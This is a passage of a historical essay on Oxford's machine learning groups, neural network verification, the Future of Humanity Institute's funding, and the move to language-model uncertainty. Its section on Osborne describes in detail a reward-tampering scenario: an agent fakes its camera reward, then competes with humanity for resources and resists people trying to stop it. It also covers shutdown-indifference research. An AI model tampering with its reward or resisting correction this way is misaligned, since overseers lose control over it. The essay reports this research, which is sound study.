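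Pixels take only whole-number values, so the region contains a finite number of pictures, and a search in the smallest possible steps would eventually cover it but take far too long. Larger steps are faster but may jump over a patch of misclassified pictures. Huang and colleagues proved that larger steps suffice if they are "minimal", which means roughly that every picture partway through a step has the same label as the picture at one of its ends. They had no practical way to compute minimal steps for a real network, so they approximated them by repeating the search in deeper layers with finer steps.

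Their smallest experiment shows why the deeper layers help. A network had learned to tell whether a point lay above or below a curve. The tool tried the eight neighbours of one point, and all got the same label, so the decision looked safe. It then searched the first hidden layer in finer steps and found a point with the other label.

Images required further shortcuts. The tool searched only the values in a layer furthest from the layer's average, because these seemed to carry the clearest information. It also divided these values into small groups and treated the groups as independent. With 150 values in groups of five, this replaces one problem of order 2¹⁵⁰ (about 10⁴⁵) with 30 problems of order 2⁵ (32).

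| Images | Network's parameters | Values the search could change | What the search found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 600,810 | 150 of 21,632 in the first hidden layer | A new label for most pictures within 100 changes, in up to several minutes |
| Small colour photographs | 1,250,858 | 500 in the first hidden layer | New labels in anything from seconds to 20 minutes |
| Large photographs in 1,000 classes | 138,357,544 | 20,000 of 3,211,264 in the second layer | One street sign became a "bird house" after 6,346 changes; another kept its label |

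All of this ran on a laptop. In a further test on German traffic signs, the tool took about 20 minutes to alter a picture of a stop sign so that the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 79% confidence.

The method was much better at finding mistakes than at ruling them out. When the search could change at most 40 values, the tool checked the digit network all the way to the output layer and found pictures safe. But the street sign it reported as safe had been checked only against changes to 0.6% of the values in one layer. Huang and colleagues acknowledged that the computation grows exponentially with the number of features and has "prohibitive complexity for larger images".

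Bunel and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because, they said, testing a limited set of perturbations gives no formal guarantee. They later listed it among "unsound" methods, by which they meant methods that can disprove some false claims but cannot prove true ones. The label is unfair to the theory, which does give a guarantee when the steps are minimal, but it reasonably describes the image experiments, which used larger steps and assumed that groups were independent.

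*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes follow-up work by Wicker, Wu and others that partly closes this gap by using a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a network's scores can change as its input changes. If the scores change slowly enough, checking a sufficiently fine grid of test pictures rules out misclassified pictures between them.

### Branch and bound

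Rudy Bunel, Ilker Turkaslan, Torr and M. Pawan Kumar, all at Oxford, worked with Pushmeet Kohli of DeepMind on complete methods, which always end in a proof or a counterexample if given enough time. Their paper, which came out in November 2017 and appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2018, uses branch and bound, an old optimisation technique.

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how it works. Let *x* lie between −1 and 1, and let

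*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

The claim to prove is that *y* is at most 1.5. The fastest way to get a bound is interval arithmetic, which tracks the lowest and highest value at each step. Since *x* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is between 0 and 1. The same is true of ReLU(−*x*), so *y* is at most 1 + 1 = 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it lets both ReLUs output 1 at once, which would require *x* to be both 1 and −1.

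So split the problem on the sign of *x*:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, ReLU(−*x*) is 0 and ReLU(*x*) is at most 1, so *y* is at most 1.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, ReLU(*x*) is 0 and ReLU(−*x*) is at most 1, so *y* is again at most 1.

These cases cover every possible *x*, and 1 is less than 1.5, so the claim holds. If the claim had been that *y* is at most 0.9, testing *x* = 1 would have refuted it, because *y* is 1 there.

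A better bound can make the split unnecessary. Over this range the graph of ReLU(*x*) never rises above the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), so ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2. Likewise, ReLU(−*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2. Adding the two gives *y* ≤ 1. In a real network, bounds of this kind require linear programming and take much longer to compute than intervals. Designers of verification tools therefore have to choose between computing a few slow bounds and many fast ones.

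Bunel and colleagues showed that two existing tools, Reluplex and Planet, used branch and bound, although their inventors had described them in the language of logic solvers. This revealed what each tool lacked. Planet, for example, computed its bounds only once, without tightening them after a split, and had no rule for choosing what to split next. The Oxford method recalculated the bounds for every new sub-problem. Before each split, it also roughly and quickly estimated how much every possible split would help, and chose the best.

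Their main test was ACAS, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The networks have five inputs, six layers of 50 hidden units and five possible recommendations, and the test set contains 188 properties to prove or refute. The new method settled 185 of them (98.4%) within an hour. Reluplex, the best of the earlier tools, settled 149 (79.3%) in two hours. The new method settled that many about a hundred times faster.

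The Oxford method spent 1.81 seconds on each sub-problem, compared with 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, so its advantage came from needing far fewer sub-problems. Choosing splits carefully reduced that number about tenfold compared with halving the widest input range. Part of the lead over Reluplex may be due to software, because the Oxford method used a commercial linear programming solver, while the older tools used a free one that was probably slower.

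The aircraft advisory networks take five inputs, but even a tiny picture has hundreds, so halving the range of one pixel hardly helps. In a longer study, *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), Bunel, Lu and colleagues therefore split on the ReLUs, treating "passes its input on" and "outputs zero" as separate cases. They scored all the undecided ReLUs in a single backward pass through the network and split on the one with the highest score.

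They tried this on a network for handwritten digits with 4,804 ReLUs. Reluplex and Planet settled none of the properties within 100 seconds, not even the easy ones. The new method settled more properties than a strong general-purpose solver. On a smaller network with 1,226 ReLUs, it also did better on the easier properties, but the general-purpose solver did slightly better on the hardest, perhaps because the scores became less accurate after many splits.

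Linear programming was now the bottleneck. Each calculation took 0.17 seconds on the smaller network and more than two seconds on the larger, so the one-hour time limit allowed about 21,000 calculations on the smaller network and fewer than 1,800 on the larger. Bunel and colleagues concluded that real applications would need solvers designed for neural networks, and suggested using graphics processors to compute tight bounds quickly.

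### Safety as correctness

In formal methods, a safety property is a requirement that some specified bad thing never happens. The term had this meaning long before anyone applied it to neural networks, and Huang and colleagues kept close to it. They defined the bad thing as a change of label inside a region, so a network can be safe at one photograph and unsafe at another. Their definition does not depend on how much harm a wrong label would do.

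Harm appears in their examples, which are mostly about self-driving cars. The funding was also linked to self-driving cars. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a British public funder, paid for the work through a programme grant on "Mobile Autonomy". Bunel and colleagues also name self-driving cars as the reason to verify networks. Their longer paper lists European and British research grants and thanks the Royal Academy of Engineering and Five AI, a company developing self-driving cars. The University of Oxford gives the title of Torr's post as the Five AI/Royal Academy of Engineering Research Chair in Computer Vision and Machine Learning. A profile covering 2014 to 2021 also names Torr as Five AI's chief scientific adviser.

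Neither group's papers list a funder of work on catastrophic risk in their acknowledgements, so philanthropic money cannot explain why these researchers were writing about safety in 2017.

Huang and colleagues did, however, call "AI safety" an important problem in the revised version of their paper, from about 2017, and cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Amodei and colleagues. So at least one Oxford group was connecting its work with the new field about a year before Gal announced OATML. The citation is slightly odd, given how doubtful Amodei and colleagues were about formal verification. It is also only a passing reference. The researchers whom Huang and colleagues thank include Ian Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, who were known for work on adversarial examples, and the paper does not discuss superintelligence.

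Torr's public descriptions of his work from 2021 do not use the word "safety". On 30 July that year, UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, named Torr one of its first five Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows. In its announcement, *Two Oxford University professors appointed first Turing Artificial Intelligence Research Fellows* (2021), the University of Oxford promises a centre to make deep learning "reliable, robust and deployable". In University of Oxford's *Professor Philip Torr named by UKRI as one of five Turing AI*, Torr speaks of making networks for vehicles and medical diagnosis "more robust and less vulnerable to adversarial interference", and of protecting them against malicious agents. The award was worth £3,063,356, according to University of Oxford's *Turing AI Fellowships*.

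Torr was elected to the Royal Society in the same year, and the University of Oxford's *Professor Philip Torr elected Fellow of the Royal Society* quotes him expressing an interest in how computer vision can help society.

The most likely explanation for the wording is that Torr did not yet think of AI safety as the name of the subject. Announcements like these are short, and applicants choose their words to suit the funder, but the description of Gal's 2019 Turing fellowship included "safe and robust AI", so a Turing fellow could use such terms. The Torr Vision Group now lists AI safety as one of its two main subjects, so the wording probably changed after July 2021.

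### How far the proofs reach

Network size is the most obvious limit, but tools have improved a good deal since 2021. Developers have compared them at an annual competition, VNN-COMP, since 2020. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for a wrong answer, which discourages guessing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools on 25 sets of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranked thirteen tools.

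The same tool, α,β-CROWN, won both times. It combines branch and bound with fast bounds that it computes on graphics processors, much as Bunel and colleagues had suggested. The 2026 problems still included the aircraft networks, but also VGG16, the large photograph network that Huang and colleagues had been able to search only in part, and a vision transformer, a more recent type of image network. Even so, Ladner and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that neural network verification "remains an open problem". (No team from Oxford appears in the rankings for either year, although the university had been prominent in the subject in 2018.)

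Whatever the size of the network, researchers still had to decide what to prove about it. The usual property allows every pixel to change by up to ε, which is easy to write down, but pictures usually go wrong in other ways. If a camera turns slightly, many pixels near the edges of objects change by far more than ε, although a person barely notices. The property does not cover fog, dirt or an unfamiliar vehicle either. Huang and colleagues recognised this and said that manipulations should represent scratches, bad camera angles and weather. In their experiments, however, they raised or lowered selected values inside the network by fixed steps, which are hard to match to specific weather conditions.

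They also identified the underlying reason, which is that an image classifier has no formal specification in the usual sense. It has to agree with human perception, and nobody can write that requirement as a formula. Researchers can instead specify robustness around one picture as a substitute.

One response is to specify the behaviour of the whole machine instead of the classifier, an approach Seshia and others have argued for. "The car does not hit anything" is easier to express mathematically than "the network recognises pedestrians", and a mistake by the classifier then matters only if it can lead to a collision. However, the proof now also needs a mathematical description of the road.

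Another, less familiar problem is that many verification methods reason about exact numbers, but computers round them. An input very close to the boundary between two labels may therefore get one label in the proof and another on the machine. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP tolerated small violations in counterexamples, so in principle one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and the judges would have to count both as correct. For 2026 the organisers required counterexamples to satisfy the original input conditions exactly, and stopped using borderline ones to mark another tool's proof as wrong. Ladner and colleagues call the new rule a compromise. Rounding matters less for a car than fog does, because the uncertain cases are extremely close to the boundary, but in those cases a proof about the network may not hold for the program that runs it.

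### Guaranteed safe AI

Alessandro Abate, an Oxford verification researcher who, like Torr, belongs to the Future of Life Institute's community on AI existential safety, helped to bring formal proof into the debate on advanced AI. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) lists him as a contributing author. Its two lead authors were David Dalrymple, of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Joar Skalse, who was also at Oxford. The other authors included Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who had written the 2015 research priorities with Daniel Dewey.

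They acknowledge the change of meaning in a footnote, explaining that they use "safety" in the broader sense common in AI and not in the strict sense of formal methods. They include systems more intelligent than people in the AI safety problem, and cite arguments that such systems could threaten human survival. The papers of 2017 to 2021 dealt with much narrower failures, such as a misread traffic sign.

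The proposal's structure, however, resembles that of the theorem Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had set out. A guaranteed safe system has a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification according to the model. The world model corresponds to φ, the assumption about the environment, and the specification corresponds to ψ, the required behaviour. In the beagle example, φ was only the assumption that no pixel changes by more than ε.

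Adding a world model addresses the complaint about artificial properties, because it allows proofs about outcomes, such as whether anyone gets hurt, and not only about a network's outputs. But the world model may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if its chance of being wrong at each step is at most ε (a different ε from the one for pixels), confidence in a proof covering *n* steps should be at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a thousand steps and an ε of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 37%.

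They rate verifiers on a scale from 0, no quantitative guarantee, to 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Ordinary testing is near the bottom. They want level 8 or above, which doesn't always require a complete proof because it includes reliable upper limits on the probability of failure. They expect AI to do much of the proof writing, since a small, simple program can check a proof even if a complicated system wrote it.

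Specifications may be harder to obtain. Dalrymple and colleagues take the example of a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world and the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. The researchers suggest starting with more manageable rules for particular machines, such as a rule that a DNA synthesiser must be provably unable to make certain pathogens.

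The main objection is that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that they at least write theirs down. This is a good answer to people who prefer testing, because testing also relies on the future resembling the test. They add that an AI capable of carrying out a complicated and dangerous plan must itself be able to predict the world well, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. That argument is weaker, because a system aiming to cause harm needs only one plan that works and can choose one whose consequences are easy to predict. The verifier's model has to cover every effect that matters for safety, whichever plan the system chooses.

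Abate had already worked on related subjects. Dalrymple and colleagues cite earlier papers by Abate and others on provably safe digital controllers (2020) and on using neural networks in quantitative verification (2023), as well as his work with Skalse on what reward functions can express. They also write that Dalrymple, Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio discovered how similar their plans were at the Bletchley summit on AI safety, which the British government held in November 2023. They call this discovery a "key causal factor" in the paper's creation.

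## 2015 to 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute and philanthropic money

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was studying the dangers of very capable AI years before Gal announced OATML, and by 2018 it had more philanthropic money than it managed to spend. If FHI or its funders changed how Oxford's machine learning researchers described their work, the evidence should include people in common, joint papers and grants. A handful of each exist, but most involve people who were already worried about advanced AI when they joined a machine learning group.

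### From human enhancement to AI conferences

FHI began in 2005 with money from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur, and spent its first years mainly on the ethics of human enhancement. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's first researchers, recounts in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that the turn to AI was partly an accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book about existential risks, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). In 2011 and 2012, FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers.

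The early papers were theoretical. In one from 2010, Armstrong looked for ways to make an AI indifferent to certain facts about the world so that, for example, it would gain nothing by stopping people from switching it off. Machine learning researchers had little reason to read these papers, and many doubted that there was any real science in AI safety. Sandberg says FHI members began to attend AI conferences regularly and publish at them partly because of this scepticism and partly out of "genuine interest from our side".

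Owain Evans, who came to FHI as a postdoc in 2015, was well suited to this. He had a doctorate in philosophy from MIT, but one of his supervisors worked on machine learning. In 2016 he and two colleagues published a paper at AAAI, a large AI conference, on how a program can learn what people want when those people are ignorant and inconsistent. For example, if someone walks to a shop and finds it closed, a program that assumes people know everything would have to conclude that they wanted the walk, when they presumably wanted something from the shop.

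### Where the money went

*Superintelligence* was a bestseller, and FHI's income rose sharply after it. The table uses Sandberg's figures.

| Period | Source | Sum | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3m | Founding the institute |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2m | Effects of future technology |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9m | Systemic risk in insurance |
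| 2015 | Future of Life Institute (FLI) | $1.8m | AI safety |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6m | General support |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3m | Training, biosecurity, AI governance |

The FLI money came from the first round of grants after the open letter of January 2015. FLI chose 37 projects from nearly 300 applicants. FLI's *$11M AI safety research program launched* includes among its examples an Oxford project on learning people's preferences from their behaviour. This matches the $227,000 grant for "Inferring Human Values", shared with Andreas Stuhlmüller, that Evans's *Curriculum Vitae* lists for 2015 to 2018.

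Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave much more, but not mainly for technical AI safety. According to Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, the largest parts of the 2018 award were for a training programme for young researchers, biosecurity, and FHI's group on the governance of AI. The donation behind the award was then the largest in the Faculty of Philosophy's history. FHI left a large part of it unspent because the faculty had little capacity to process new appointments and later froze them.

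All of these sums went to an institute in the philosophy faculty. Gal's, Torr's and Kwiatkowska's groups relied on research councils and companies for funding, and philanthropists made grants directly to Oxford engineers only after 2024. If FHI's money affected the machine learning groups before then, it must have done so through people.

### Evans and OATML

Evans knew Oxford's machine learning researchers before he worked at FHI. In 2014, while still at MIT, he introduced them to Venture, a programming language for probability models. In 2015 he spoke to the university's probabilistic programming group about learning human preferences. In 2017 he presented "Trial Without Error" at an Oxford machine learning workshop and at an AI safety seminar that FHI ran with DeepMind.

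"Trial Without Error" is about keeping a system safe while it learns from rewards. A person watches and blocks any dangerous action. A classifier, called a blocker, learns from the person's decisions and eventually takes over.

The blocker reappears in the only paper from these years that Evans wrote with Gal's group. In *Generalizing from a Few Environments in Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) asked whether an agent that had encountered a danger in training would avoid it in a new environment. Zac Kenton, Angelos Filos and Gal listed the University of Oxford as their affiliation, and Evans listed FHI.

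Kenton and colleagues used a five-by-five grid with some walls, one goal and one square of lava. The agent scored +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping onto the lava, and either event ended the game. If it did neither within 50 steps, it scored nothing. In the easier version, called Full, the agent saw the whole map. In Reveal, it uncovered a three-by-three area at a time as it moved, so it had to explore to find the goal. They counted running out of time as an acceptable failure and touching the lava as a catastrophe.

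They started from a standard method, the deep Q-network. For each situation *s* and move *a*, a neural network estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect from making that move and playing as well as possible afterwards. The correct values satisfy

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r* + max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)],

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the next situation, E is an average over what might happen, and the maximum is over the next moves *a′*. Training reduces the gap between the two sides. The trained agent then picks the move with the highest estimate. On an unfamiliar map the estimate for a step into lava may be much too high, and nothing in the method warns of this.

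Kenton and colleagues made two main changes:

- An ensemble of nine separately trained networks, whose average estimate the agent followed.
- A blocker, trained on a record of which moves had ended in lava. If it judged the agent's chosen move too dangerous, the agent tried its next best move, and the game ended if no move was acceptable.

They also tried dropout and a majority vote among the nine networks. Each agent trained for a million games on between one and 1,000 maps, then played on maps it had never seen, without further learning.

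The ordinary agent still stepped onto lava on new maps, even after it had learned to play 1,000 training maps almost perfectly. The rates were fairly low (the scale on the Reveal graph runs up to 9%), but the agent had met lava many times in training and the rule never changed. Most of the modified agents had fewer catastrophes. In one example, a single network would have moved left into the lava, while the average of all nine avoided it. The blocker also helped, but with more than 100 training maps the agent using it reached the goal less often than the ordinary one, possibly because the blocker stopped too many harmless moves. Its other weakness matters more outside a grid. It recognised danger only one step ahead, so it could not prevent a move that made disaster unavoidable many steps later.

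In July 2019 Kenton and colleagues released a longer version that added CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The same kinds of changes did not significantly reduce catastrophes in CoinRun, but disagreement within the ensemble helped predict a catastrophe a few steps ahead, early enough to ask a person for help. Filos and Gal used the same idea a year later for cars in a simulator.

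The paper combined Evans's blocker with the ensemble from research on uncertainty. It also shows how easily the two sides could share a vocabulary, since it used "catastrophe", FHI's word for the end of civilisation, to mean a red square. But the collaboration was small and may have depended on Kenton, who had already worked with Evans on a 2018 report about predicting people's considered judgements. OATML's *Group Members* lists him as a postdoc only from 2018 to 2019.

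### Scholars, affiliates and students

FHI reached other departments most directly through doctoral scholarships, which it launched in 2018. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight scholarships for students starting in 2019, in subjects including computer science and mathematics. Winners got full funding and a desk at FHI. Open Philanthropy later gave $939,263 for new doctoral positions, according to a copy of its grant notice in Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — New DPhil Positions*.

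Sandberg recalls scholars in law, engineering, computer science, clinical medicine and zoology, so some of the money probably reached students in the departments where Gal and Torr worked. He does not name the scholars, so it is hard to say how many of them belonged to the machine learning groups.

FHI also had doctoral affiliates, who could have outside funding. The institute's notice *Next steps for departing research scholars* lists Ondrej Bajgar as an affiliate who was leaving FHI's training programme for an Oxford doctorate in autonomous machines. A research council and DeepMind were funding his doctorate.

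Fazl Barez had a similar status and later joined the Torr Vision Group. On a personal page whose latest news is from December 2023, Barez lists a research council scholarship next to the FHI affiliation and says that he leads the group's safety research. This is the clearest path from FHI to Torr's group. However, Barez's doctorate was on safety and interpretability, so the group gained someone who already worked on the subject.

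Sebastian Farquhar was also interested in existential risk before he began his doctoral research on uncertainty. In January 2017 the Global Priorities Project, which FHI ran jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, published *Existential Risk: Diplomacy and Governance*, with Farquhar as lead author. He joined Gal that year and spent much of his doctorate on Bayesian methods for large networks. In a later profile for MATS, a training programme in AI safety, Farquhar says his main professional goal is to reduce the expected harm from catastrophic outcomes of artificial general intelligence. A reader could not have inferred this goal from his papers on Bayesian methods, which resembled other research in the field.

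Alessandro Abate's side of the computer science department also had a link to FHI. A photograph in Sandberg's history shows Joar Skalse at a discussion of AI safety in FHI's offices in January 2018, six years before he and Abate worked on the proposal for guaranteed safe AI.

FHI's influence on Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann is harder to establish. Both started doctorates with Gal in 2019 and became known for their research on Covid-19. OATML's dated notices do not connect either of them with FHI, although FHI researchers also ran a pandemic forecasting project. In June 2022 Brauner gave talks and workshops on risks from advanced AI to German scholarship holders. This was five months before ChatGPT appeared, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted his interest. In August 2023 he wrote in *TIME* about extinction risk from AI. He also worked on a large survey of AI researchers led by Katja Grace,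 who had started the survey series with Evans and others at FHI, and he wrote "How to Catch an AI Liar" with Mindermann, Gal, Evans and others. Both men therefore had contact with Evans, but it seems to have begun after they started with Gal.

### Osborne and the argument about reward

Maike Osborne had the oldest connection. The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, which began in 2011 and helped to pay for FHI, also produced Frey and Osborne's estimate of how many jobs computers could take over. A decade later Osborne co-wrote a paper about whether people would survive advanced AI.

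*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) starts from an ambiguity in learning from rewards. Suppose a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to an AI agent as its reward. The agent has to work out what the reward depends on. The reward could be the number on the box or whatever number the camera sees, and both theories fit all the data so far. If people send a large reward because they are pleased, the agent may decide that sending the reward is what pleased them, and Cohen and colleagues write that "no observation can refute that".

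The agent can test the camera theory by holding a paper with a "1" on it in front of the lens. Suppose the box shows 0.6, the agent has 1,000 steps left, and it gives the camera theory a probability of only 10%. The test takes one step and loses at most 0.6 points. If the theory is right, the agent can collect an extra 0.4 points on each of the other 999 steps. The expected gain is 0.1 × 999 × 0.4, or about 40 points, so a rational agent tries it. The test succeeds because the reward does come from the camera.

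After that, the only threats to a perfect score are events that might move the paper, such as people trying to take back their camera. More energy and equipment always make the score slightly more secure, so the agent ends up competing with humanity for resources. In an article for The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

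The conclusion assumes that the agent is good enough at forming theories to think of the camera, that it would lose little by running the test, and that it can defeat people who try to stop it. Cohen and colleagues also discuss proposed solutions, such as agents that plan only a short way ahead, imitate people, avoid risk, or infer goals from human behaviour, but they have doubts about all of them.

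Three years earlier, *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) had offered one possible answer by proposing changes to what an agent tries to maximise. An agent that judges every plan by its current reward function gains nothing from rewriting that function, because the current function gives no points for doing so. This works if designers can write down a function that scores the state of the world. The agent with the camera has only a stream of numbers whose meaning it must guess, so the fix does not obviously apply to the case that worried Cohen.

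A more basic objection is that trained systems may not pursue reward at all. In training, reward is a signal used to adjust a network's weights, and the finished network may never represent it. People who make this objection often compare training to evolution, which favoured ancestors who had many children, yet produced people who use contraception. Cohen discussed both points in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The objection is a good reason not to apply the argument to every system trained with rewards. It has less force against the kind of agent Cohen and colleagues wrote about, which forms theories about its reward and plans to maximise it.

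Osborne is the best candidate for an established Oxford machine learning researcher who changed subject after contact with FHI. Sandberg counts Osborne and Cohen among the FHI staff who spoke to Parliament. But Osborne had signed the open letter on AI in 2015, and the paper continued work Cohen had already begun. Cohen's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) had already set out a design for a very capable AI with no incentive to gain power in the outside world. The work has continued, most recently in Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

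### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowships

Gal's students received philanthropic money in 2019 and 2020 that did not pass through FHI. It came from the Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship, which funded doctorates at any university. Each year until the end of the fifth year of the doctorate, a fellow received a $40,000 stipend, $10,000 for research costs, and tuition fees, according to UCSB GradPost's *The Open Phil AI Fellowship now accepting applications* (2020).

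| Year | Fellows and applicants | Total award | Oxford fellows (supervisors) | Research they described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 of more than 180 | $1,245,000 | Chris Maddison (Teh, Doucet); Ruth Fong (Vedaldi) | Inference and optimisation; what networks represent internally |
| 2019 | 8 of more than 175 | $2,325,000 | Aidan Gomez (Gal, Teh) | Scaling networks towards trillions of parameters |
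| 2020 | 10 of more than 380 | $2,300,000 | Clare Lyle (Gal, Kwiatkowska) | Why networks generalise to new data |

According to *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class*, Open Philanthropy chose fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and a wish to put the long-term effects of AI at the centre of their work. Fellows then had a "broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable, and the 2020 call was open to any topic in AI. The fellowship also included one or two gatherings a year where fellows could meet.

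Daniel Dewey, whom FHI had hired as one of its first technical researchers, assessed the first two classes and helped to assess the third. So FHI indirectly influenced who got this money. But none of the four Oxford fellows described their research as AI safety in their published profiles, and OATML did not use the term when it announced Gomez's and Lyle's awards.

Gomez's profile mentions a "humanist stance" on the risks of machine learning, but his technical aim was to make networks much larger, and the fellowship money did not make him a safety researcher. He went on to co-found Cohere, which builds language models. In July 2021 two other OATML students presented a paper there that they had written with him, Lyle, Gal and others. People who think larger models are the main source of danger might call this the opposite of safety work. A defender of the fellowship could reply that it is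 useful to have founders who have thought about the risks.

Lyle stayed closer to theory. She gave a talk in October 2020 on causal inference and generalisation in reinforcement learning, and later helped organise two workshops on machine learning for drug discovery. Generalisation matters for safety because a model that fails on new data may fail dangerously, as the agents on the lava maps did. But Open Philanthropy's profile of her describes the work as theory and better algorithms, a description that would also fit the work of a student with no interest in the long-term effects of AI.

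The funder seems to have chosen people it hoped would do something useful later, which was a poor way to buy a change of wording. It was more explicit about its aims for a smaller scheme in 2018, which gave about $159,000 to two students. According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *AI Scholarships — Scholarship Support (2018)*, the purpose was to expand technical AI safety by supporting "value-aligned" researchers early in their careers, meaning people who already shared the funder's concerns.

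### Did FHI change minds or attract people who already agreed?

The selection of people already interested in safety explains most of the known cases. Farquhar had written about existential risk before he joined Gal, Barez had specialised in safety before joining Torr, and Cohen had been designing unambitious AI before the paper with Osborne. Gal had also written about AI safety at Cambridge. FHI's scholarships required research that would improve humanity's long-term prospects, so they mainly went to students who had that interest or could write a convincing application about it.

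Persuasion is harder to document because people rarely record when they change their minds. Kenton and Osborne may be examples of it. FHI may also have persuaded people who never visited it. *Superintelligence* was widely available, and a student who read it in Toronto or Berlin and then applied to Oxford would look like a case of selection. FHI would still have influenced that student, but this influence would have little to do with being in the same city, and it should have affected other universities about as much.

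In Oxford, FHI gave people who cared about catastrophic risk a desk, a salary and colleagues at a time when few computer science departments would have hired them to work on it. In *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, Ough credits its researchers with some of the first experimental work on AI alignment. He points to Jan Leike, who spent time there before helping to develop the method of training language models on human feedback that companies now use. Without FHI, Evans might not have been in Oxford to work with Gal's group.

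### The freeze and the closure

FHI was largest just before the pandemic, with around 40 staff. The Faculty of Philosophy then stopped it from hiring or raising funds, a freeze that Sandberg dates to 2020 and Ough to late 2020. FHI's AI governance group left in 2021 to become an independent organisation, and by June 2022 FHI had shrunk to its 2017 size. This timing fits poorly with the idea that closeness to FHI changed the machine learning groups. Torr was still describing his work without the word "safety" in July 2021, months after the freeze began, so his group's wording changed while FHI was in decline.

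Accounts of why FHI closed differ. Its staff complained of suffocating bureaucracy and calculated that getting one small grant into their account had taken 308 emails. A former colleague, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, wrote that FHI had suffered badly for being uncooperative. In January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for a racist email from 1996, and the university suspended him while it investigated. It cleared him that August and told him the affair had nothing to do with the closure.

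In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the institute's remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher who had joined in 2019, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker asked him to return his computer. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024 and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue its work.

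## 2022 to 2024: the move to language models

By the time FHI closed in April 2024, Gal's and Torr's groups had both shifted much of their research to language models. The code releases on OATML's homepage show roughly when Gal's group made the change. It released a model of proteins in May 2022 and a method for choosing training examples in April 2023. The next two releases, in June and July 2024, were for detecting false answers from language models and for a study of AI models trained on AI-generated data.

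### Why older measures fail on text

An image classifier has a fixed list of answers that exclude one another, so a dog that is a beagle is not also a poodle. A language model has no such list. It picks tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

*p*(*s* | *x*) = *p*(*s*₁ | *x*) × *p*(*s*₂ | *s*₁, *x*) × *p*(*s*₃ | *s*₁, *s*₂, *x*) × …

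Entropy computed from these probabilities mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, give the example of a model asked for the capital of France. If it gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "Rome" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94, using natural logarithms. If "Rome" is replaced with "It's Paris", the entropy is still 0.94, although the two Paris answers now have a combined probability of 0.9. Adding their probabilities before computing the entropy lowers it to 0.33.

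Length also distorts the measure. Each extra token multiplies the probability by a number below 1, so a long answer looks less likely than a short one with the same meaning. Researchers often correct for this by averaging over the tokens, which has had some practical success but has little theory behind it.

Some of the group's older tools were too expensive to use with large language models, since few people can afford to train an ensemble of them. Kuhn and colleagues used a single unmodified model, without dropout or other Bayesian changes. They also gave up mutual information, which OATML had used to measure epistemic uncertainty.

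### How semantic entropy works

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers differ in meaning. A program asks the model the same question, usually ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It groups the answers that mean the same thing and computes the entropy over the groups.

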